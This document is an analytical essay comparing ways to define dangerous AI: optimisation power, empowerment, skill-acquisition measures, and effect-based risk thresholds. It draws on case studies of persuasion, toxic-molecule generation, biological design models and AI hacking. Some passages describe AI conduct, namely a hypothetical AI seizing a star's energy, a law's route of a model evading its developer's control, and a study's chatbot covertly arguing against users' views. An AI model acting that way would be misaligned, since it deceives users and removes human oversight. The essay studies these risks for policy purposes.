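An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One in a million is about 20 bits.

To use the formula, an evaluator has to supply the system's preferences and a way of counting outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, also assumes a default, meaning what would probably happen if the system did nothing. The way of counting alone can change the result. Suppose an attacker wants to shut down a power station that has ten switches, and only one combination of them shuts it down. If the evaluator counts two outcomes, running and shut down, a successful attack scores 1 bit of power. If the evaluator counts every combination of switches, the same attack scores 10 bits.

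Readers' comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* include several objections to using the formula as a definition of intelligence. In one example, someone not very bright learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and then has more power over outcomes than Einstein. In another, a brilliant AI runs on a computer with no connection to the outside world and has no power at all. As a measure of danger, the formula gives reasonable results in both cases, since people should worry about who has the password to a weapons system however clever that person is.

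Another comment raises the more serious problem that the formula counts only what the system cares about, while much of the harm to people could come from side effects it doesn't care about. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads can exert at most about 1 bit of optimisation power, since half the outcomes already satisfy that goal. Yet it might vaporise the coin and then take over an entire star's energy to make sure the coin was really gone. An evaluator could replace the system's preferences with a ranking of outcomes by harm to people, but then the definition would no longer avoid mentioning people.

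Empowerment avoids the need to know what a system wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a general measure of control that could apply to any combination of sensors and moving parts. They define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect:

empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; S).

A is the agent's sequence of actions and S is the sensor reading that follows. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the number of bits S provides about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) the agent can reach by varying the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. If chance plays no part in what follows those actions, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and detect.

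For example, suppose a robot on an open grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. It can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, or about 1.6 bits. With two steps on the open grid it can reach 13 squares, or about 3.7 bits. An evaluator therefore has to specify the actions, the sensors and the number of steps to look ahead.

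Empowerment is a poor measure of danger because it depends on what an agent can sense. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain, it reflects both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. If the robot's position sensor breaks, its empowerment falls to zero although it can still move. A machine that could release a poison but could not detect the result would gain no empowerment from it. Empowerment also treats all detectable differences alike, so a single switch that launches a missile adds at most 1 bit, less than the robot gets from moving around an empty floor.

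### Skill and the speed of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that a system can be very good at a task without being intelligent, because a program with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still fail when something changes. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors (what the system knew at the start), experience, and how much the tasks differ from those it has seen before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

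The phrase "over a scope of tasks" matters because, without some limit on the tasks, no learner can be better than any other. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose a system has to predict the third digit of a string of zeros and ones, and every string is equally likely. Half of the strings that start with 0, 0 continue with 0 and half with 1, so any method of prediction is right half the time. A method can do better only if some strings are more likely than others.

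Hernández-Orallo warns against reading too much into the theorems, because real problems aren't equally likely. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, which doesn't weight environments equally. Both are right, but their replies also show that ranking one system above another depends on unequal weights, so whoever designs a test has to specify which tasks it favours.

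Chollet's definition of intelligence names no species, but the tests built on it depend on humans for both their assumptions and their difficulty. A test can compare two learners' efficiency fairly only if they start with similar knowledge. Chollet therefore favours tasks that suit people, and argues that tests of general AI should compare it with humans and assume similar prior knowledge. The ARC-AGI tests use only "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas about things like objects and numbers that people have from early childhood, and avoid language and facts about the world.

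AI scores on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, rose quickly in 2026. In March, people could solve every environment while the leading AI systems scored below 1% (Chollet, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning.

The software affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning effort settings, and its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter. Astra also used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which came from tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

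ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to show that a later model is better, which would be a problem for a regulator who had planned to set successive thresholds on the test.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. The bigger problem for assessing danger is that Chollet's measure is designed to discount skill that comes from massive experience. The flaw-finder might need billions of examples to learn its one skill. It would then get a low score for efficiency but be just as dangerous to the hospitals whose software it broke into.

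### Scales that describe the task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, first rates tasks, not systems. It uses 18 scales, each with a written guide for rating how much of one kind of ability or knowledge a task demands. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each task from 0 to 5 on 16 of these scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal expression and knowledge of natural science.

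With those ratings, an evaluator can compare a model's success rate at different levels of demand. If the model usually succeeds on tasks that need level 3 logical reasoning and usually fails at level 4, its logical reasoning ability lies between the two. Repeating this for each scale gives a profile of the model's abilities. The evaluator can then compare that profile with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed.

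This is useful for judging danger because an evaluator could rate the steps of an attack on the same scales and predict which steps the model can't do. The prediction would be wrong if the model had another way of doing a step, or if the step depended on an ability that none of the scales covers.

Whether the scales avoid human comparison depends on how their levels are defined. *Scales++* describes a rating as reflecting how much an ability contributes to completing the task, which an evaluator can judge without testing a sample of people. But if a guide defined level 4 as work that only a specialist could do, or level 2 as something most adults could manage, the definition would again depend on a human baseline. However the levels are defined, the dimensions resemble a list of human abilities. They include understanding other minds and knowledge of everyday customs, and an ability that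 people lack would have no scale of its own.

### Human choices and human comparisons

These measures have more in common than their formulas suggest. Hernández-Orallo writes a system's average performance as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M.

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of each task, and E[R(π, μ)] is the system's expected result on it. Universal intelligence has this form, with computable environments as the tasks and 2^(−K(μ)) as the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist also has this form, with ten domains weighted at 10% each. In both cases, someone had to choose M and p.

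Other general measures also depend on human choices, as every usable measure does. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, depends on which text the evaluator uses, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, depends on the benchmarks. Optimisation power and empowerment aren't averages over tasks, but an evaluator must still decide what counts as an outcome or an action.

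A species-neutral measure is still possible. People chose the length of the metre, but a building's height in metres doesn't depend on how tall people are. A committee could likewise fix a set of tasks and weights, and a model's score would be the same even if no human had ever tried the tasks. The score would also keep its meaning after models had surpassed people at everything, when no higher human baseline would be left to compare them with.

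The comparison with the metre fails in one respect, because a different unit of length would not change which of two buildings is taller, whereas a different reference machine reversed the ranking of X and Y. The choice of tasks and weights therefore affects which systems a law restricts. Lawmakers would need a reason for that choice, and the simplicity of an environment has no obvious connection with harm.

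### General ability and danger

Even if a committee settled all of this and produced a trustworthy measure of general ability, a low score wouldn't show that a system was safe, because a system can be dangerous without high general ability. Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, as an example of an agent that plays one complex game superbly but has very low universal intelligence. The flaw-finder would also score very low. If describing the task of breaking into a network took 50 bits, doing it perfectly would add at most 2^(−50), less than a quadrillionth, to the flaw-finder's score. A realistic network would take far more than 50 bits to describe, so the task would count for even less.

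General ability is also not strictly sufficient for danger. An agent like AIXI can eventually learn a great deal about almost any environment, but it starts with no knowledge of ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving, although it would beat Google's self-driving software in environments unrelated to driving. An agent also needs a way to act. The brilliant AI on the disconnected computer could do nothing until somebody connected it or took its advice.

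Closing these gaps is easier than interpreting the flaw-finder's low score. Training already gives today's language models a great deal of information about the world, and companies routinely connect them to the internet. A system that also learned unfamiliar tasks quickly could probably pick up dangerous skills that its developer had never tested for. A high score on a general measure is therefore a good reason to test further and restrict access in the meantime, even though it doesn't show what harm the system could do.

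If hazardous skills rarely appeared in real systems without high general ability, a low score on a general measure would also be some reassurance.

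## The case for defining danger by its effects on people

A developer can measure a model's general ability without learning who might get hurt, or how badly. An effect-based definition starts with those questions.

On this view, danger is a relation between a system and the things it can damage. Chocolate is dangerous to dogs in amounts that people eat safely, so how dangerous it is depends on who eats it. A vet's warning about chocolate has to mention dogs, but it doesn't compare chocolate with a dog. Similarly, a definition of dangerous AI should mention people as the potential victims, not as the model of a mind. An effect-based definition also counts the people poisoned by a machine that can release a poison but can't detect the result. Such a machine scored zero on measures of control over outcomes.

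### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is whatever can do the damage, such as an earthquake. Exposure is the people and property it can reach, and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. A strong earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard with no exposure. The same earthquake under a city built to withstand shaking has high exposure but low vulnerability.

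For the flaw-finder, the imaginary system that can only find security holes, the hazard is its skill combined with someone willing to use it. Suppose 400 hospitals run a program with a hole in it, and a quarter of them couldn't treat patients if the program stopped. An attack that reached them all would halt treatment at 100 hospitals. With the flaw-finder's skill unchanged, that number would be 50 if half of the 400 had bought different software, or 20 if all 400 had kept the program but good backups had cut the share that depended on it to 5%.

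*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, makes the same point about real models. Capability is a key factor in the risk, but so are the number of malicious people, their resources, their willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

### A chain of five steps

Most severe harms require an attacker to get several things right in a row. Take an abstract plan with five steps. Without AI, the attacker has a 0.5 chance of success at each of four steps and a 0.01 chance at the remaining one. If each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have worked, the chance that the whole plan works is their product:

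0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

| Situation | Four easier steps | Hard step | Whole plan | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 each | 0.01 | 0.000625 | 1 |
| AI helps with the easier steps | 0.6 each | 0.01 | 0.001296 | About 2 times |
| AI makes the easier steps certain | 1 each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 16 times |
| AI helps with the hard step only | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 50 times |
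| The same AI, after a new defence | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.003125 | 5 times |

An AI that did the four easier steps perfectly would add less to the risk than one that gave the attacker a 50% chance of completing the hard step and no other help. An evaluator who averaged scores across the five steps would wrongly rank the first AI as more dangerous.

In the last row, a defence cuts the chance of success at one of the easier steps from 0.5 to 0.05. The risk falls tenfold, although the AI hasn't changed.

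Repeated attempts can increase the risk as much as greater skill can. If the attacker can retry the hard step without raising an alarm, and each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 69 tries give about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^69). A model that is no better at the step than an unaided person, but can try it 69 times in an afternoon, would therefore create about fifty times the risk of a single try.

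The calculation does use one human measurement, the 0.01 rate at which people manage the hard step by themselves. Without it, nobody could work out how much the AI added, which is what an uplift trial measures. But the final risk, 0.03125, would be just as alarming if no person had ever attempted the step.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

"Could cause severe harm" is a loose standard, since almost anything could. Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make limits too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences.

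The proposed alternative is a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For each nuclear plant, British regulators call an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

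A risk threshold can apply directly to a decision, such as whether to release a model. It can also help a developer choose a capability threshold. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt the five-step plan, and a government will accept one success every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. If p is the chance of success at the hard step, then

expected successes per year = 10 × 0.5⁴ × p = 0.625p.

To keep this below 0.05, p must stay below 0.08. The developer can test whether people of the relevant skill manage the hard step more than 8% of the time with the model's help. If they do, the model needs further safeguards. The 8% limit comes from the harm a government will tolerate, and would be the same whether experts succeeded at the step 5% or 90% of the time.

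A company can also measure different hazards in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, it may not notice that it has set a stricter limit on hacking than on biology. If it sets the limit in advance, it will find it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung don't think anyone can estimate AI risks well enough to base decisions on the estimates alone. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, because this means weighing harms to the public against benefits and costs.

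### What the laws say

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, works in roughly this way. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm from a developer's work with such a model. The model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in the wording that a committee analysis for the California Assembly gives, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of these things:

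- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm and these routes as alternatives, but the statute requires both. A model that escapes its developer's control meets the definition only if the escape creates a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or huge losses.

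The law still compares models with humans in two ways. It uses "expert-level" help as a standard of performance, and its list of crimes borrows legal categories for human conduct. Neither requires the model to have a human profile of abilities. The law first filters models by computing power, covering only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines the harm but lets large developers choose their tests, requiring them to describe the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk.

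The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, covers more kinds of harm. It names four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It also treats exposure and vulnerability as sources of risk, so signatories must consider how many people use the model, the balance between attackers and defenders, and whether particular groups are especially vulnerable. But they must define the levels at which risk becomes unacceptable in terms of capabilities, and can add estimates of risk. This is close to what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended the year before.

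On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". People in the industry usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, but the order's term sets no level of capability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the term as whatever an existing statute counts as artificial intelligence. That statute covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people define, which would include a program that recommends films.

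A legal definition with a real threshold could still follow, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language on the term (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on the day of the order, agreeing to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

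### Beating the best humans at tasks that matter

Some definitions combine performance with effects. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a system's capability "advanced" if the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion.

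This definition combines a performance threshold, beating the best humans, with a condition on what the system could bring about, since the tasks must confer power. It excludes a superhuman chess program, which a performance threshold alone might include. Because the definition refers to today's world, the list of tasks can change as society does.

Comparing AI with humans makes most sense for contests such as military strategy, where success depends on how good the opponent is. It makes less sense where the victim isn't competing, since cheap copies of a mediocre AI hacker can do damage without outperforming anyone. Carlsmith was writing about AI systems that might seek power for themselves, so his definition didn't need to cover every weaker system that people could misuse. A regulator who used it as a general test of danger would miss those weaker systems.

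Persuasion, which is on Carlsmith's list, is a good test of how much winning a contest differs from having an effect, because researchers have recently measured both.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

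The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points.

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but forcing the AI to write messages about as short and as slow as theirs left it level with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restriction.

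Another experiment measured behaviour. Each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

So AI has met a human-performance threshold for persuasion, at least in short text conversations with strangers, but the effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That was still 1.5 points more than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

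### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These people had agreed to discuss a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

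Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the covert effect on the full scale was just statistically significant.

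Limited exposure is part of the explanation. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But exposure can't explain everything. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If encountering it had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), five times what Velez and colleagues found. A passing mention is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

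An evaluator using a threshold of "more persuasive than the best humans" would rate the ability the same in both settings, even though the effect differed tenfold. An evaluator concerned with effects would ask who can get people into long conversations, how many people, and what they could be talked into. The answers could be reassuring about a company that wants to nudge voters by slipping remarks into chats about recipes, but they are less reassuring about a fraudster who needs to hold one victim's attention for 14 minutes.

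The covert experiment doesn't show that the danger is negligible either. Velez and colleagues used restrained instructions and did not train the model to persuade, as a determined company might. They point out that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a mediocre persuader that everyone talks to could have more influence than a brilliant one with few users.

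### Judging harm before it happens

A forecast of catastrophe is hard to check because nobody can safely let the catastrophe happen. An effect-based definition seems to require evidence of such harm, whereas a capability test gives results quickly.

Other industries deal with this by studying the steps that lead to an accident. No manufacturer has ever flown a new aircraft for the billion hours, or about 114,000 years, needed to confirm that it meets the limit. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a crash. AI developers can likewise test the steps that lead to harm separately, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones.

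The comparison with aircraft makes the danger from AI look easier to estimate than it is, though. Engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail, and those failures don't involve an attacker looking for the weakest point. Errors also multiply when estimates are chained together. If five estimates could each be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 32 if all the errors ran in the same direction, or typically by a factor of about five if the errors were independent.

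Estimates of how much a model multiplies a risk are more reliable than estimates of the total risk. In the five-step plan, the AI that helped with the hard step multiplied the risk by 50. That figure holds whatever the chances of success at the other four steps, as long as the AI didn't change them. A developer who can measure the change at the hard step can therefore calculate the increase without knowing the original risk. But someone still has to estimate the total risk to decide whether it is acceptable, and a company has a reason to estimate low. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

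### Harms that nobody listed

Like performance thresholds for particular hazards, chains of steps cover only the harms that someone has imagined.

Defenders can reply that this is a limit of the evidence, not the definition. If a system causes mass deaths in a way no one foresaw, an effect-based definition implies that it was dangerous all along and that whoever failed to see this made a mistake. On a human checklist, the same system could have correctly received a low score. The distinction is sound, but it does little to help a regulator who has to act before the deaths occur.

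Starting with the people who could be harmed is more useful. Nobody can list all the abilities an unfamiliar system might have, but the things that keep people alive are fairly well known: clean water, food, power, hospitals, and institutions that stop people from killing each other. An evaluator can ask what protects each of these, then check whether a model weakens that protection. This would miss some routes to harm, but it doesn't depend on guessing which abilities matter.

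Laws can be narrower than the view behind them. California's SB 53 covers only specific routes to harm, so a model that caused enough deaths to meet its threshold in some other way would fall outside its definition. The law also leaves out some harms that people have already foreseen. Swinging an election by mass persuasion would not count as a catastrophic risk because it kills nobody and destroys no property, but the European code covers it under manipulation.

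### When the defences change

A judgement based on effects can change even when the model doesn't. In the earlier example, the developer had to act once the model raised success at the hard step above 8%. After the defence cut success at another step to 5%, the same limit on harm would allow success at the hard step to reach 80%. A company might reasonably complain that it can't plan around a threshold that other people's decisions can move so far.

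The verdict should change because the defence has reduced the risk. A law that ignored the defence would restrict a model that had become much less dangerous, and would give nobody credit for the protection. But changing the verdict becomes a problem if the defence later fails. Suppose a developer releases a model that brings the success rate at the hard step to 80%, and the defence then lapses. Expected successes rise from 0.05 to 0.5 a year, or from one every 20 years to one every two. The developer can withdraw the model if it runs it on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights.

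A developer can allow for this by stating which defences a safety judgement relies on and repeating the judgement when those defences change. For a release that can't be undone, the developer should assume the weakest defences likely while people are using the model. This makes the danger threshold more stable, but it sometimes restricts a model that current defences could handle.

### Victims other than people

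A definition that mentions only harm to people leaves out other beings that might suffer. For example, an AI system could help someone spread a disease that killed millions of wild birds but no people. Under SB 53, the birds' deaths would matter only if they counted as property damage, as the deaths of farm animals might.

This is a serious moral complaint, but it concerns who counts as a victim, and the method works whichever victims are included. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability can be assessed for birds as well as for hospitals. A legislature could add harm to animals to the definition, or harm to AI systems if it came to believe that some of them could suffer. It would then have to decide how much each kind of harm counts, and measure vulnerability in creatures that can't report it. Thresholds for human deaths also involve moral choices, which Koessler and colleagues say regulators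 rarely make explicit.

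## Have dangerous capabilities appeared in systems unlike human minds?

The flaw-finder is imaginary, so it can't show whether any real system has become dangerous while scoring badly on a human checklist. If some have, the argument from animal minds gives regulators a practical reason to stop relying on the checklist. If every serious hazard has come from broad models that also do well on human tests, the checklist may be good enough for now.

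The most useful cases to check are drug-discovery software, models that design DNA and proteins, a general model whose hacking ability rose sharply, and large teams of AI agents.

### What counts as a miss

Access to a system often comes in stages, with a few specialists or selected companies getting it before the public does. A definition's rating therefore depends on when a test based on it would have flagged the system. The definition "warned" if the flag would have come before anyone was using the system, "warned late" if it would have come while only specialists or selected users had it, and "missed" if it would have come after that or never.

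After any surprise, it's easy to describe a test that would have caught it, so a fair comparison includes only tests that people were using at the time, or had already proposed, for that kind of system.

### Toxic molecules from drug-discovery software

Organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. To prepare, the company used its own software to generate harmful compounds. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software produced 40,000 molecules within hours, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, gives the time as under six hours.

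The company didn't make any of the molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The review concludes that the study showed how easily people could redirect such software, but not how poisonous the molecules were. An attacker would still need to choose a molecule, make it and use it. The software helped with one of the five steps in the calculation, and that step may not have been the hard one.

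Software that proposes chemical structures is very unlike a human mind. It can't hold a conversation, plan a day or remember a face, so it would score close to zero on a checklist of human abilities.

The people who built it had missed the danger too. They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". Applying an effect-based definition would have meant asking what harm the software could do, and when they did ask, they had an answer the same day. But they asked only because of the invitation, when the software was already in use, and an effect-based definition is little help to developers who don't think to apply it.

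A threshold based on human performance would have needed a baseline, such as how many toxic molecules a good chemist can propose in a day. Drug-discovery software seems to have had no such threshold.

### Models that design DNA and proteins

Biological AI models learn from large amounts of biological data, such as gene sequences and protein structures, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*. Some only make predictions, such as how a protein will fold, while others generate new sequences, much as a language model generates sentences.

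Researchers have used two AI models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting phages worked in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes this as a step from designing parts to designing whole biological systems. But the review, from September 2026, found no published study of a new human pathogen that AI had designed from start to finish and researchers had confirmed to work. A dangerous pathogen would need several traits that the phage work didn't involve. Another study cited in the review found that Evo 2's working phages were all similar to known ones.

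Assessments of biological risk from AI have changed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models and biological tools of that time posed no immediate risk. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) reports significant concerns about current biological models. Better models explain part of the change, though Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes progress in the spring of 2026 as steady and incremental.

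The most systematic ratings come from RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which assessed 57 leading biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of them red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools in the dangerous group were fully open-source, which would be eight of the 13. They also report no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers weren't keeping the riskier tools more private.

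The published rating for those eight tools could only have come after anyone could download them. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is building an observatory that should give earlier warning. Developers can address possible harm before release, as Evo 2's did when they left the genomes of viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Other researchers later got around this by training the model further, though the ability they recovered was modest.

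In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test these models before release for abilities that could enable large-scale harm. In practice, this defines dangerous capability by its effects. It also avoids a problem with human baselines, which is that scientists usually compare these models with nature or earlier software instead. For example, AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier design methods, but this result doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a human expert.

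### The rise in hacking ability in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a general language model, so it resembles people more than a program that writes DNA does. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, it cited a leap in the model's hacking skills and restricted access to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model of the same class on 9 June. The public model's safeguards send requests on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to a weaker model.

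A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write code that exploits it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, looked at these skills separately in its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

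Simulated attacks provide similar evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether an AI can take over a simulated network called Cooling Tower without help. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The jump was hard to see at first. Some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. On several of the tests, leading models already scored close to the maximum, so a much better model could score only slightly higher. The gap became obvious when researchers released harder tests. A threshold based on the old tests might have put both models above the line without showing how far apart they were.

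The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, so much of the increase could have come from people searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried the model and it found one minor flaw. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

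Epoch AI also describes a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and AISLE is reporting its own results. But if the claim holds up, some of this ability had already spread through models that anyone could download. Nobody would have seen a sudden jump, and monitoring only the most advanced models would have missed it.

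Warnings about exploitation appeared well before April. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute has tracked hacking ability since 2023 with progressively harder tests, whose difficulty levels are named after human skill, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, points to a notable jump in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. So performance tests detected the rise, although their scores are mostly success rates, which an evaluator could read without comparing the model to people.

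A measure of general ability would have been less specific. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's use of a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and doesn't think Mythos Preview broke the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. A regulator watching only that index would have seen a stronger model but no sign that hacking deserved special attention. Epoch's hacking index also doesn't refer to human performance, and it did show the jump. But it came out on 11 June, when selected organisations had already been using the model for two months.

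### Teams of agents

In the cases so far, an evaluator at least knows which system to test, but that may change. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general ability could first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent searches for company news, another extracts figures from documents, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator combines the results into a financial report.

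Such a group "may lack a clear moment of arrival", and people may not recognise it at first. Its abilities could grow slowly as agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinating program. In the second case there would be no new model to test, and every agent might already have passed its own evaluation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching for tasks that a group can do routinely but no member can do alone. They are describing what could happen in large future networks and do not report an existing case.

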